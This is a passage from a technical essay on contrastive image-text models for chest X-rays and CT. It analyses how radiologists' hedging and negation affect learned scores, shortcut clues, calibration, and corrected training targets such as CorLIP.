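Suppose there are two kinds of X-ray, with and without pneumonia, and the image encoder can tell them apart even when radiologists can't. Pneumonia is present in 10% of all X-rays. Writer A adds "cannot exclude pneumonia" by habit, so pneumonia is present in 10% of the X-rays for which A uses the phrase, too. Writer B uses it only when in real doubt, and pneumonia is present in half of those X-rays. A accounts for 70% of the phrase's uses, so the rate of pneumonia across all its uses is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.22.

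For an X-ray with pneumonia, the ratio p(x|t)/p(x) is 0.22/0.10, or 2.2, and its logarithm is 0.79. For one without, it is 0.78/0.90, or 0.87, with a logarithm of −0.14. The phrase therefore favors pneumonia images by 0.93:

| Reports from | Pneumonia when the phrase appears | Score, pneumonia | Score, no pneumonia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 50% | 1.61 | −0.59 | 2.20 |
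| A and B | 22% | 0.79 | −0.14 | 0.93 |

The difference is a change in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The phrase raises the log-odds of pneumonia from −2.20 (a probability of 10%) to −1.27 (22%). Given the phrase and two X-rays, only one of which shows pneumonia, the ideal model would assign a probability of 72% to the one with pneumonia. The correct probability is 50% if A wrote the report and 90% if B did.

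A single vector for the phrase matches neither writer's usage, and a richer representation wouldn't fix that. Uesaka and colleagues represent each text by a set of weighted vectors, so that it can cover a broader range of images. Even with such a set, the ideal score would still be the pooled one, because A and B write identical words and nothing in these X-rays shows which of them wrote the phrase.

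The learned value also depends on each writer's share of the uses. If A wrote only 30% of them, the pooled rate would be 38% and the difference 1.71, even though neither writer had changed how they used the phrase.

### Doubt as something visible

Two kinds of X-ray are too few for a phrase about doubt, since doubt often comes from how an X-ray looks. Suppose instead that there are three kinds. B uses the phrase only for hazy patches, while A still uses it indiscriminately:

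| X-ray | Share of all X-rays | With pneumonia | Ratio, B only | Ratio, A and B | Score, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs | 86% | 1.6% | 0 | 0.7 | −0.36 |
| Hazy patch | 10% | 50% | 10 | 3.7 | 1.31 |
| Dense consolidation | 4% | 90% | 0 | 0.7 | −0.36 |

Pneumonia is still present in 10% of X-rays overall and in 22% of those with the phrase. But the phrase now fits hazy X-rays best, and it fits obvious pneumonia no better than clear lungs. The model has learned to treat the phrase as a visual category rather than a weak form of pneumonia. This keeps more of what B meant than a single "positive" or "negative" label would. A's habit reduces the phrase's association with hazy patches from a factor of 10 to 3.7.

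### Images that identify the writer

So far, the image has contained no clue to who wrote the report. Now return to X-rays with and without pneumonia, but let A and B work at different hospitals with recognizably different scanners. Each hospital takes half of the X-rays, and 10% of its patients have pneumonia:

| X-ray | Share of all X-rays | Share of X-rays with the phrase | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
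| A's hospital, pneumonia | 5% | 7% | 1.40 | 0.34 |
| A's hospital, no pneumonia | 45% | 63% | 1.40 | 0.34 |
| B's hospital, pneumonia | 5% | 15% | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| B's hospital, no pneumonia | 45% | 15% | 0.33 | −1.10 |

The difference between pneumonia and no pneumonia is now 0 at A's hospital and 2.20 at B's, both exactly right. The phrase still has one vector, so the correction comes from the image vectors. The drawback is that the phrase now also indicates the hospital. A healthy chest at A's hospital matches it about four times as strongly as a healthy chest at B's, and at a third hospital the right value may differ from both writers' values.

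The claim that a radiology model would learn this is an inference from well-documented facts. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to identify the hospital from a chest X-ray. The networks were correct for 99.95% of images from the National Institutes of Health and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai in New York. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether the image came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department for all 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colors inverted.

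Networks trained to detect pneumonia also used such clues. Zech and colleagues built training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, but varied how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the split was even, AUC was 0.739 at the two hospitals and 0.732 at a third. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 at the third.

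Hedging may have contributed to the original imbalance. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, partly because the Mount Sinai labels counted findings that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues add that radiologists may differ in how readily they mention a possible finding.

Contrastive models can pick up irrelevant clues too, as those networks trained on labels did. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added matching but meaningless identifiers to images and their captions. A CLIP model they fine-tuned and a smaller model they trained from scratch both came to rely mainly on the identifiers. Two remedies helped only partly. Natural traces are subtler than planted ones, but Ramos, Stojnić and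 colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that the similarity between two images' encodings can depend on the camera model and on image compression. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a contrastive audio model only to predict upcoming sound, yet a simple classifier using its features identified the speaker, out of 251, with 97.4% accuracy.

None of these experiments involved hedging phrases. Within one hospital, the effect would also require that particular radiologists tend to read X-rays from particular machines or departments. A's reports probably contain other stock phrases, so a model may also be able to recognize A from the text. But a short prompt lacks those phrases, so a model that had learned to recognize A's style couldn't use it there.

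### The word "pneumonia" on its own

A text encoder uses the same weights for all sentences, and in its training text the word "pneumonia" appears mostly in hedges and denials. The vector for the bare prompt "pneumonia" may therefore partly reflect the doubtful cases, though this too is an inference. An ideal model would instead treat "pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia" as separate texts, each with its own images.

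The Lunguage++ counts give an idea of how large the effect could be. They include 214 hedged mentions of pneumonia, with an average probability of 0.42, and 32 outright ones. If an encoder recognized denials but ignored hedging phrases, it would associate "pneumonia" with X-rays that have about a 50% chance of showing the disease, even if every outright mention was correct. If it also ignored denials, the chance would be 28%. Ignoring hedges should hardly affect prompts for an enlarged heart, which radiologists rarely hedged about in these reports.

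Tests on ordinary photographs offer some indirect support. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) describes pasting a second object into photographs and asking CLIP to classify the original one. Accuracy was lower when the two concepts rarely appeared together in the training captions, with a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and a measure of how strongly the concepts were associated. CLIP's recognition of a concept thus depends on what usually accompanies it. But the test used pairs of objects, and a word like "possible" doesn't name anything visible in a photograph.

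### The missing base rate

Comparing two prompts discards the base rate, the share of patients who have the disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. This would happen even if radiologists never hedged. Suppose they always wrote either "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" and were always right, and pneumonia is present in 10% of X-rays. For an X-ray whose appearance implies a 30% chance of pneumonia, the ratio is 0.3/0.1, or 3, for "pneumonia" and 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, for "no pneumonia". The two-prompt softmax gives 3/3.78, or 79%:

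| Actual chance of pneumonia, given the X-ray | Two-prompt output |
|---|---|
| 2% | 16% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 50% | 90% |

An output of 50% here means the patient is as likely as average to have pneumonia. The order of the patients stays the same, so AUC doesn't reveal the problem, and a threshold chosen on labeled cases, as was done for CheXzero, compensates for it.

In theory, simply adding the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score (here −2.30 for pneumonia and −0.11 for its absence) turns the 79% back into 30%. Uesaka and colleagues include this term in a classifier they prove is close to optimal under certain conditions. The usual zero-shot formula, as given in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025), omits it. The claim that real radiology scores are too high for this reason is again an inference, because a badly chosen temperature or a poor fit can also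 distort them, and measured calibration reflects all these causes together.

The choice of frequency also matters. Uesaka and colleagues' term is the frequency of the texts in the training data, which would predict what a radiologist is likely to write. To estimate the probability of disease, the user needs the frequency of the disease among the patients on whom the hospital will use the model. This can be an advantage, because a clinic where 2% of patients have pneumonia can use its own figure. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) estimates the frequencies from the new data, assuming that CLIP initially treats all classes as equally common.

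That assumption may fail if a prompt is itself biased. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft variant that CLIP scores too low when its name omits the manufacturer. Awkward naming and rarity both shift a class's scores by a fixed amount, so the text alone isn't enough to tell which is responsible. The paper's method prepares a correction for each explanation and uses the images to choose between them. If a model learned the word "pneumonia" partly from doubtful cases, part of the damage might look like such a shift, and a hospital could mistake it for a difference in how common the disease is.

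### Where the ideal model breaks down

The examples assume unlimited data. "Cannot be excluded" occurred only 71 times in the Lunguage++ reports, and in a sample that small, a true rate of 22% could easily show up as anything from 12% to 32%. The learned difference would then be between about 0.2 and 1.4 instead of 0.93. MIMIC-CXR as a whole is more than a hundred times larger, so this sampling error matters less for common phrases than for rare combinations of a phrase and a finding. According to Poole and colleagues, batch size doesn't change the optimum, but it can affect whether training reaches it. Gao and colleagues trace failures on radiology reports to unpaired reports that also fit an image.

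The encoders must also be flexible enough. Stuart and Wolf prove that CLIP's two-encoder design can approximate any joint distribution of images and texts. This requires enough dimensions in each embedding and, when similarity is a cosine, a learnable temperature. But Uesaka and colleagues point out that an exact fit could require more dimensions than there are distinct items in the data, which is infeasible in practice.

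A fixed temperature sets another limit. At 0.5, the value in BioViL, scores can range only from −2 to 2, so for a given text the model can favor one image over another by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55. B's version of "cannot exclude" needs a factor of only 9, but a definite phrase that is right 95% of the time about a finding present in 10% of X-rays needs a factor of 171. A model with that temperature would have to treat the definite phrase as weaker evidence than it is, which makes its scores more like those of the hedged phrase.

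Finally, each text in the examples concerns one finding. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) makes a related simplification, assuming that an image and its text are independent once their shared feature is known. In that setting, a hedge could be related to the image only through the finding. Real reports describe many things at once, and a radiologist may hedge mostly about one kind of patient. If A writes "cannot exclude pneumonia" mainly for patients in intensive care, the model will partly associate the phrase with breathing tubes. More data would only make it learn this association more reliably.

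### Averaging over many writers

Inconsistency may be less harmful than this example suggests. If nobody knows who wrote a report, 22% is the correct probability for the phrase. In a collection with hundreds of writers, one person's habits should hardly matter, and in the surveys, groups of doctors gave similar average answers even when individuals disagreed. If a model only has to rank X-rays, learning the right order of "likely", "possible" and "cannot exclude" might be enough.

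This works when the writers' differences are unrelated and tend to cancel, and when the model's users deal with a similar mix of writers. Habits that a whole department shares don't cancel. If fear of lawsuits leads most radiologists to add "cannot exclude pneumonia" to reports on harmless X-rays, adding more of their reports gives a more precise estimate of the phrase's diluted meaning.

The average also gives more weight to writers who use the phrase more often. Imagine ten radiologists who each write the same number of reports. Nine are like B and use the phrase in 1% of their reports, while one is like A and uses it in 30%. That one radiologist supplies 77% of the uses, so the pooled rate is 19%, while the average of the ten radiologists' own rates is 46%. Having more writers therefore helps only if no small group of habitual hedgers supplies most of the uses. A researcher could begin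 to check this in MIMIC-CXR with the residents' anonymous identifiers.

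## A training study that changes which texts count as matches

Contrastive models trained on real reports fall well short of the ideal model in the worked example. Gao and colleagues trained several on MIMIC-CXR and found that the standard training method fails in two ways. They blame the paired-identity target, because many texts in a batch are also true of other patients' images. When they count those texts as matches, the AUC rises sharply. This correction requires deciding which images "possible pneumonia" is true of.

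### Two failures of the standard target

Gao and colleagues used 60,000 pairs of frontal X-rays and reports, and tried the whole report, the Impression section alone, or one random sentence at a time as the text. With 128 pairs in a batch, the mean zero-shot AUC over 14 categories rose and then fell, while the training loss kept improving. The AUC fell from a peak of 0.661 to 0.601 with whole reports, from 0.681 to 0.611 with Impressions, and from 0.682 to 0.665 with single sentences.

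With 1,024 pairs in a batch, the models learned almost nothing. The AUC stayed near 0.5, and the loss stayed near log 1,024 (about 6.93), which is the loss of a model that assigns every text in the batch the same probability. This is odd, because CLIP models for ordinary photographs usually benefit from large batches.

Overfitting alone doesn't explain the late decline. Gao and colleagues also trained a classifier on labels with the same images and image encoder, and its AUC did not fall late in training. The contrastive target was therefore the most likely cause.

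### False mismatches

A caption like "my dog in a red hat" probably fits only one photograph in a batch, but "no pleural effusion" fits most chest X-rays. The paired-identity target, which counts only an image's own text as a match, therefore creates false mismatches by pushing many images away from a statement that is true of them.

Gao and colleagues counted false mismatches in 1,000 batches of MIMIC-CXR data. In a batch of 128, a sentence denying lung opacity was also true of 85 of the other 127 images on average. A sentence reporting lung opacity was true of 14 others, and one reporting a fracture was true of two. The proportions hardly change in batches of 1,024, so the counts are about eight times as large.

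Researchers working on CT had already run into this problem. *Large-scale and Fine-grained Vision-language Pre-training for Enhanced CT Image Understanding* (2025) notes that finer matching made it worse, because it greatly increased the number of normal samples in each batch. Its remedy also reduces false mismatches, but Gao and colleagues explain more fully how these mismatches damage training.

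### Splitting the gradient

Suppose a batch has eight texts, and four of them, including the image's own, are true of a given image. The paired-identity target *e* puts 1 on the image's own text. A compatibility target *q* instead gives equal credit to every true text, so with *m* = 4 each gets 0.25. If *p* stands for the model's current shares, the push on each entry of the similarity table splits into two parts:

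$$e - p = (q - p) + (e - q)$$

The semantic part, *q* − *p*, pulls the image toward everything that is true of it. The identity part, *e* − *q*, singles out the image's own text from the other true ones. An untrained model gives all eight texts a share of 0.125, so the pushes are:

| Text | Standard push | Semantic part | Identity part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image's own text | +0.875 | +0.125 | +0.75 |
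| Each of the three other true texts | −0.125 | +0.125 | −0.25 |
| Each of the four untrue texts | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |

As the model learns, the identity part stays the same, while the semantic part shrinks and disappears once each of the four true texts has a share of 25% and the untrue ones have none. The loss is then −log 0.25 = log 4, or about 1.39. A model that judges texts only by whether they are true of the image can't get below this loss, which is log *m* for *m* true texts.

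To reach a loss of 0.69, the model would have to give the image's own text a share of 50%, so it would need to tell which of four true texts came with the image. Unusual wording might help, as might a marker or medical device visible in the X-ray. A real model can gain from memorizing pairs because it trains on a limited set, whereas the ideal model in the worked example had unlimited data and couldn't. Learning these clues lowers the training loss but doesn't help zero-shot classification, because a prompt like "pneumonia" contains none of them.

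Gao and colleagues found signs of this in their MIMIC-CXR model. They used phrases about an enlarged heart to see which part of each X-ray the model matched most strongly. When the AUC peaked, the best-matching point lay inside the area radiologists had marked 39% of the time. By the end of training, this fell to 21%, and in the examples they show, the match had drifted from the heart to markers and devices.

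Larger batches contain more false mismatches, which makes the identity part relatively stronger. At the start of training, with *B* pairs in a batch, the ratio of the squared pushes is:

$$\frac{\text{identity}}{\text{semantic}} = \frac{B(m-1)}{B-m}$$

In the example, this ratio is 6. For a sentence denying lung opacity, the MIMIC-CXR counts give a ratio of about 260 in a batch of 128 and about 2,100 in a batch of 1,024.

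Those ratios probably overstate the harm, because they describe pushes on the similarity table, and the effect on the networks can be much smaller. The identity pushes add up to zero (0.75 − 3 × 0.25), so they would cancel if the text encoder gave all four true texts the same embedding. They affect the networks only to the extent that the encoder gives those texts different embeddings. The formula also doesn't predict the batch size at which learning stops, since the ratio is already large at a batch size of 128, where the models do learn.

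### The same failures with cubes and spheres

Radiology reports differ from web captions in many ways, and any of them might cause the failures. To isolate the effect of shared facts, Gao and colleagues built an artificial dataset called CLEVR-Radiology. Each picture shows two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder in roughly fixed positions, to stand in for anatomy. Each object has a color, a size and a material, any of which can be normal or abnormal. A program writes each report from templates, with sentences such as "The sphere is unremarkable."

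The program records the facts behind every picture and sentence, so it is always clear whether a text is true of a picture. Of the 60,000 reports, 56,751 have a unique wording, but the pictures contain only 3,027 different combinations of properties. Many reports with different wording therefore describe the same combination.

Both failures recurred. In moderate batches, accuracy rose and then fell while the loss improved, and in batches of 4,096 the model didn't learn. Gao and colleagues had calculated the loss floor from the program's settings alone. Accuracy peaked around when the loss reached that floor, which is good evidence for their explanation of the decline.

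The templates contain no hedging phrases and no words that radiologists interpret differently. Both failures can therefore occur without hedging, so a late drop in a radiology model's AUC is not evidence that hedged reports caused it. The experiment can't show how much harm hedging does, because it has no hedges to remove. The program could fairly easily add some by writing "possibly red" at known and inconsistent rates.

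### CorLIP

The correction, called CorLIP, changes only the training target. Before training, a program extracts the findings that each report describes as present or absent, and CorLIP treats this list as the true state of the image. The program also extracts the findings from each candidate sentence. A sentence matches an image if everything it asserts agrees with the image's list, and CorLIP divides the target equally among all the matching sentences.

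Longer texts can partly match an image. A report that agrees with the image on four of its five findings gets a score of 0.8, and the program then scales the scores for each image so that they add up to 1.

Gao and colleagues tried two extraction programs. CheXbert is a text network that assigns CheXpert-style labels, and they used 13 of its findings. MedGemma, a medical language model, filled in a list of 30 findings that also distinguishes left from right. They trained all the models on the same 60,000 pairs and tested them on MIMIC-CXR and two other collections, CheXpert and VinDr:

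| Training | MIMIC-CXR, peak AUC | MIMIC-CXR, final AUC | CheXpert AUC | VinDr AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, whole reports | 0.661 | 0.601 | 0.798 | 0.830 |
| Standard, sentences | 0.682 | 0.665 | 0.821 | 0.831 |
| CorLIP with CheXbert, sentences | 0.816 | 0.814 | 0.856 | 0.837 |
| CorLIP with MedGemma, sentences | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.866 | 0.873 |

The late decline nearly disappears with corrected training on sentences, but not with more data. With 120,000 pairs, the best standard run still declined after peaking at 0.706, while CorLIP with CheXbert reached 0.865. Corrected training on sentences also worked in batches of 1,024 and 2,048, but corrected training on whole reports or Impressions still failed at 1,024.

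The improvement from 0.682 to 0.816 on MIMIC-CXR comes partly from learning the test's own categories. The test labels follow the same labeling style as the CheXbert list, so the correction trains the model on the distinctions the test measures. The other two collections give better estimates of what the correction adds. On those, the gain over standard sentence training is 0.035 and 0.006 with CheXbert, and 0.045 and 0.042 with MedGemma.

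Other ways of softening the target also give part of the improvement. Gao and colleagues retrained the method from *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (Ko and Park, 2025), and it reached 0.789 on MIMIC-CXR. They didn't repeat the runs with different random starting points, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

The correction also helped on abdominal CT, with a different image encoder and 25,528 scans. Standard training peaked at an AUC of 0.679 with whole reports and 0.758 with sentences, and corrected training with sentences reached 0.793. Most of the gain came from splitting the reports into sentences, but the correction probably helped too, because the 95% intervals for the two sentence models don't overlap (0.745 to 0.772 for standard training and 0.780 to 0.806 for corrected training).

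### What CorLIP does with "possible pneumonia"

"No pleural effusion" is either true or false of an X-ray, but "possible pneumonia" is much harder to judge because it describes a radiologist's doubt as well as a patient. In their theory, Gao and colleagues allow a finding to be "uncertain" as well as "present" or "absent". Their X-ray experiments, however, count every uncertain finding as absent, and the program in their CT experiment ignores uncertain findings.

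The study didn't vary either rule, so we can only infer their effects. The rule for X-rays treats "possible pneumonia" as equivalent to "no pneumonia", so the phrase counts as a correct match for X-rays whose reports deny pneumonia. An X-ray whose report reads "possible pneumonia" counts as a match for "no pneumonia" and a mismatch for "pneumonia".

The rule gives stranger results for "or", the most common hedging phrase in the Lunguage++ reports. If a sentence says that an opacity is pneumonia or atelectasis, the rule marks the opacity as present and both pneumonia and atelectasis as absent. The sentence then matches an X-ray with an opacity and neither cause, but not one where the radiologist was sure that the opacity was pneumonia.

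The X-ray rule would treat 407 of the 439 pneumonia mentions in those reports as meaning that pneumonia is absent, and more than half of the 407 are hedged. If the hedged mentions carry the average probability of pneumonia that Rabaey and colleagues estimated, about 22% of the 407 would concern patients who had pneumonia, even if every outright denial was correct.

Training then doesn't reward the model for separating "possible pneumonia" from "no pneumonia". Gao and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a list that merges findings in the left and right lungs. They point out that a model no longer rewarded for distinguishing two cases may retain less information about the difference, though it isn't forced to represent them identically. The same presumably applies to uncertainty, so a network that initially represents some of the meaning of "possible" might continue to do so.

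This would barely affect a mean AUC over 14 categories, so CorLIP could do well on average and still learn a poor concept of pneumonia. *CXR-Retrieve* (Erez, Kimhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.1% of the CheXpert labels for all the images in MIMIC-CXR were uncertain. Most labels are blank because the report doesn't mention the finding, but even among the rest, only 11% were uncertain.

The CT rule is more cautious. If a sentence contains only a hedged finding, the program extracts no fact from it, and CorLIP uses the standard target, which matches the sentence only to its own scan. The correction therefore doesn't remove false mismatches for these sentences. If two scans had the same "possible" finding, described in the same words, each would still count as a mismatch for the other's sentence.

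### Comparing targets for one hedged report

Suppose an X-ray's report says "possible pneumonia", and the probability of pneumonia is 0.4. The batch contains three candidate texts: the X-ray's own report, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia".

| Treatment of the hedge | "Possible pneumonia" (own text) | "Pneumonia" | "No pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard paired-identity target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain means absent | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
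| Uncertain means present | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Graded by probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The second row follows Gao and colleagues' rule for X-rays. The graded target is an illustration that they didn't test. It scores each text by the probability that the text is true: 1 for the X-ray's own text, 0.4 for "pneumonia" and 0.6 for "no pneumonia". Dividing these scores by their total of 2 gives the soft target in the last row.

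If training succeeded perfectly on this X-ray, a zero-shot comparison of the two prompts would give pneumonia a probability of 0% in the second row, 100% in the third and 40% in the last, while the standard target doesn't favor either prompt.

A model can't distinguish every X-ray from every other, so a group that it can't tell apart is a more realistic case. The CheXpert example had 100 hazy X-rays, of which 20 were labelled positive, 40 uncertain and 40 negative, and 36 of the patients were ill. Averaging the targets over this group gives a two-prompt output of 20% if uncertain means absent, 60% if it means present and 36% with the graded target. Training the contrastive model now involves the same choice between U-Zeros and U-Ones as training a classifier on labels.

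Even with the graded target, a real model's output wouldn't be a probability, because most findings are denied more often than they are asserted. Each image's target adds up to 1, so it is split among a few texts for an X-ray with pneumonia and among many for one without. If a batch contains ten copies of "no pneumonia" for each "pneumonia", and we ignore the images' own texts, the 20% from the hazy group becomes 71%. This happens because the base rate is missing, as in the worked example, and CorLIP doesn't restore it.

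A graded target also needs a probability for each hedge. Judging by the CT comparisons and the CheXpert results, a single number for "possible" would be wrong for many findings. Another option is to treat "uncertain" as its own state, so that an X-ray reported as "possible pneumonia" matches only others whose reports are uncertain about pneumonia. That would remove the false mismatches between hedged reports without deciding how likely pneumonia is, but it would group "most likely" with "cannot exclude".

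### Attempts at graded training

No one appears to have trained a contrastive radiology model on a graded target for hedges. Gao and colleagues leave uncertainty to future work, and the closest alternatives keep hedges out of training.

Erez and colleagues built another soft target from labels, for a system that searches X-rays with queries such as "atelectasis and no pneumonia". Their model trains on short captions that include only findings labeled positive or negative, so it never learns from hedged findings. In the main test, any X-ray without a positive label for pneumonia counts as a correct result for "no pneumonia", even if its report says "possible pneumonia". They also report a stricter test that requires a confirmed absence.

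In *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched the names of findings to small regions of CT scans. They used a language model to label each mentioned finding as present, absent or uncertain, and ignored the uncertain ones in training. On chest CT, the mean AUC was 0.877 with these labels, 0.865 when they flipped a random fifth of them, and 0.851 when they counted denials as positive mentions. They didn't test another way of handling the uncertain findings.

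The loss was large for one finding, even though the mean suggests that a model can tolerate many mistakes about what a report asserts. Counting denials as positive lowered the AUC for fluid around the heart from 0.948 to 0.736. The training reports deny this finding more than ten times as often as they assert it. Errors that always go the same way and concentrate on one finding can do far more harm than random ones. Counting hedged pneumonia as absent is a milder error of the same kind.

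Graded targets exist for ordinary classifiers. In *Learning to estimate label uncertainty for automatic radiology report parsing*, Olatunji and Yao (2019) objected that labels of 0 and 1 force image models to make confident predictions in doubtful cases. In *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers (2024) used a language model to estimate the probability of each finding from each MIMIC-CXR report, then trained an image classifier on those probabilities.

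On X-rays that radiologists had labeled from the images, the classifier's average AUC was 0.923, compared with 0.919 for one trained on categorical labels. These averages give more weight to findings with more precise results. With equal weights, the averages were 0.876 and 0.874, and the difference was not significant. Graded targets therefore improved ranking slightly at best. Their main advantage should be better calibration, which AUC doesn't measure.

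Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues have published their probabilities for all of MIMIC-CXR, so a researcher could build a graded version of CorLIP's target without labeling anything new. The probabilities are rough. On a test set of 506 X-rays, they differed by an average of 22 percentage points from the estimates a radiologist made by looking at the images, though other radiologists who looked at the same kind of images did worse.

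## Whether text encoders tell "pneumonia", "possible pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" apart

A graded target for "possible pneumonia" can help only if the text encoder gives the phrase a different embedding from "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Almost no studies have tested this for hedging phrases. Researchers have tested negation much more often, and in many models the word "no" changes the embedding too little, including models trained on radiology reports, which contain many negated findings.

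### Tests with the word "no"

In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) tested image retrieval with CheXagent, a chest X-ray model from Stanford. They wrote 99 prompts that asserted or denied a pleural effusion, and for each prompt the model retrieved ten images from a set of 70, half of which showed an effusion. CheXagent did worst on the negated prompts, often returning X-rays with an effusion when the prompt ruled one out.

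Fine-tuning only the text encoder on 230 other images improved accuracy on negated prompts. Standard contrastive training raised it by about 10%. Every training prompt concerned effusion, so about half of the prompts treated as wrong for an image were actually true of it. A second method paired each example with a prompt of the opposite meaning and an image of the opposite condition, and raised accuracy by nearly 15%. Both methods slightly lowered accuracy on positive prompts. Because the image encoder did not change, the original image embeddings must already have contained usable information about effusion. But with 70 test images and one finding, the size of the gains is very uncertain.

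*NAST* (Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti, 2026) is a larger test that controls for meaning. It uses multiple-choice questions built from 6,965 X-ray studies, with each question written twice, once with a denial such as "no cardiomegaly" and once with an affirmative equivalent such as "normal heart size". All seven medical models did worse on the denials. For the general-purpose CLIP, the gap was 15.4 percentage points, and fine-tuning on negated statements cut it to 2.8. Some of the equivalents are loose. For example, *NAST* pairs "no pneumonia" with "aerated alveoli", though other diseases also fill the air spaces. But this looseness probably doesn't explain why every model did better on the affirmative wording.

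CLIP can fail badly at negation on ordinary photographs. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) gave CLIP four captions per image. On one photo collection, it picked the right caption 82% of the time when that caption said something was present, but only 3% when it said something was absent. Chance was 25%. Some wrong captions were false denials, such as "This image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog. A model that ignores "not" will pick that caption because it mentions the dog.

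Standard scores can hide the problem entirely. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Medical Contrastive Learning of Positive and Negative Mentions*, scored X-rays in two ways: by their similarity to a positive prompt alone, and by comparing a positive prompt with a negative one. On CheXpert, a model called CARZero had an AUC of 0.909 with positive prompts and 0.144 with both, so adding the denial made it rank patients mostly backwards. Here is how that can happen:

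| | "Pneumonia" | "No pneumonia" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray with pneumonia | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| X-ray without pneumonia | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

In these invented numbers, the sick patient scores higher than the healthy one on both prompts. The gap is larger for the prompt that denies the disease, so subtracting that prompt's score from the other's ranks the healthy patient higher. Not every model behaves this way. MedCLIP's result, for example, rose from 0.528 with positive prompts alone to 0.819 with both positive and negative prompts.

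Wu and colleagues trained their own model on whether each sentence agrees with an image's report, contradicts it or concerns something else. It scored 0.915 with positive prompts alone and 0.922 with both positive and negative prompts. The same design trained without the contradictions scored 0.899 with positive prompts alone and 0.463 with both, so the difference was small unless negative prompts were included. The training labels were positive or negative, with no category for hedged statements.

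### Why the loss rewards small words so little

Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave this behavior its usual name in 2022, when they called CLIP-style models "bags of words" because they respond to which words a caption contains and largely ignore how the words fit together. Ko and Park cite this as a reason to expect the models to have trouble with negated terms. If one text in a batch mentions a dog and the others mention a bridge and a cake, the nouns are enough to match each text to its image.

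Words like "possible" and "no" matter only when two texts in the batch are otherwise alike, and even then some matter more than others. Suppose an X-ray comes with two candidate texts that differ by one word. A text encoder that ignores the word scores both texts equally, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Suppose also that the image encoder detects pneumonia perfectly, and that pneumonia is present in 95% of the X-rays described as "pneumonia", 42% of those described as "possible pneumonia" and 2% of those described as "no pneumonia". The 42% is Rabaey and colleagues' average estimate for hedged mentions, and the other two figures are invented.

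| Texts to tell apart | Loss if the encoder ignores the word | Lowest possible loss | Reward for the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| "Pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia" | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| "Possible pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

So learning "possible" reduces the training loss about a third as much as learning "no" does, because X-rays with hedged reports come from a mixture of sick and healthy patients. With whole reports the reduction is even smaller, since the model can usually match a report to its X-ray using some other sentence.

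To look for the effect in the embeddings, Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negated captions for each object and plotted the resulting vectors. The two groups overlapped in CLIP and in NegCLIP, a version that Yuksekgonul's team had fine-tuned with harder wrong captions. ConCLIP, a version trained specifically on negation, separated the groups but put the denials of all objects in nearly the same place, so "no dog" and "no cat" became hard to tell apart. A text-only encoder separated the captions both by object and by negation, which suggests that the difficulty lies in how CLIP trains its encoder rather than in the sentences themselves. Larger versions of CLIP, up to 632 million parameters, did no better.

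Alhamoud and colleagues blame the training data, because web captions rarely mention what is absent. Their fine-tuning results partly support this. CLIP's accuracy on one set of multiple-choice questions rose from 39.2% to 47.3% after training on captions with added negations, but fell to 34.7% when it was trained on the original captions instead. Accuracy reached 54.4% when the training data combined the captions with added negations and sets of four captions that differed only in what they affirmed or denied.

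A scarcity of negated text can't be the whole explanation in radiology, though. By Wu and colleagues' rough count, about 49% of MIMIC-CXR samples contain a negative mention, yet models trained on them still handle negation badly. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the problem comes from how training compares images with text, which fits the radiology results better. Even if a batch contains many negations, a model learns little about "no" when the loss seldom depends on it.

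### CXR-Align and negated reports

Ko and Park put this to the test with whole reports. Their benchmark, CXR-Align, starts from real reports on abnormal X-rays. A language model first splits each report into sentences about one finding each and removes comparisons with earlier images. A program then picks a finding that is present, and the language model deletes every sentence about it. This gives a shortened report. Adding a stock denial such as "No edema is seen" at a random place gives a negated one. For each X-ray, the tested model has to prefer the original report, first to the negated version and then to the shortened one. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results on the 2,323 cases from MIMIC-CXR:

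| Model | Original preferred to negated | Original preferred to shortened |
|---|---|---|
| GLoRIA | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| BioViL | 60.5% | 61.0% |
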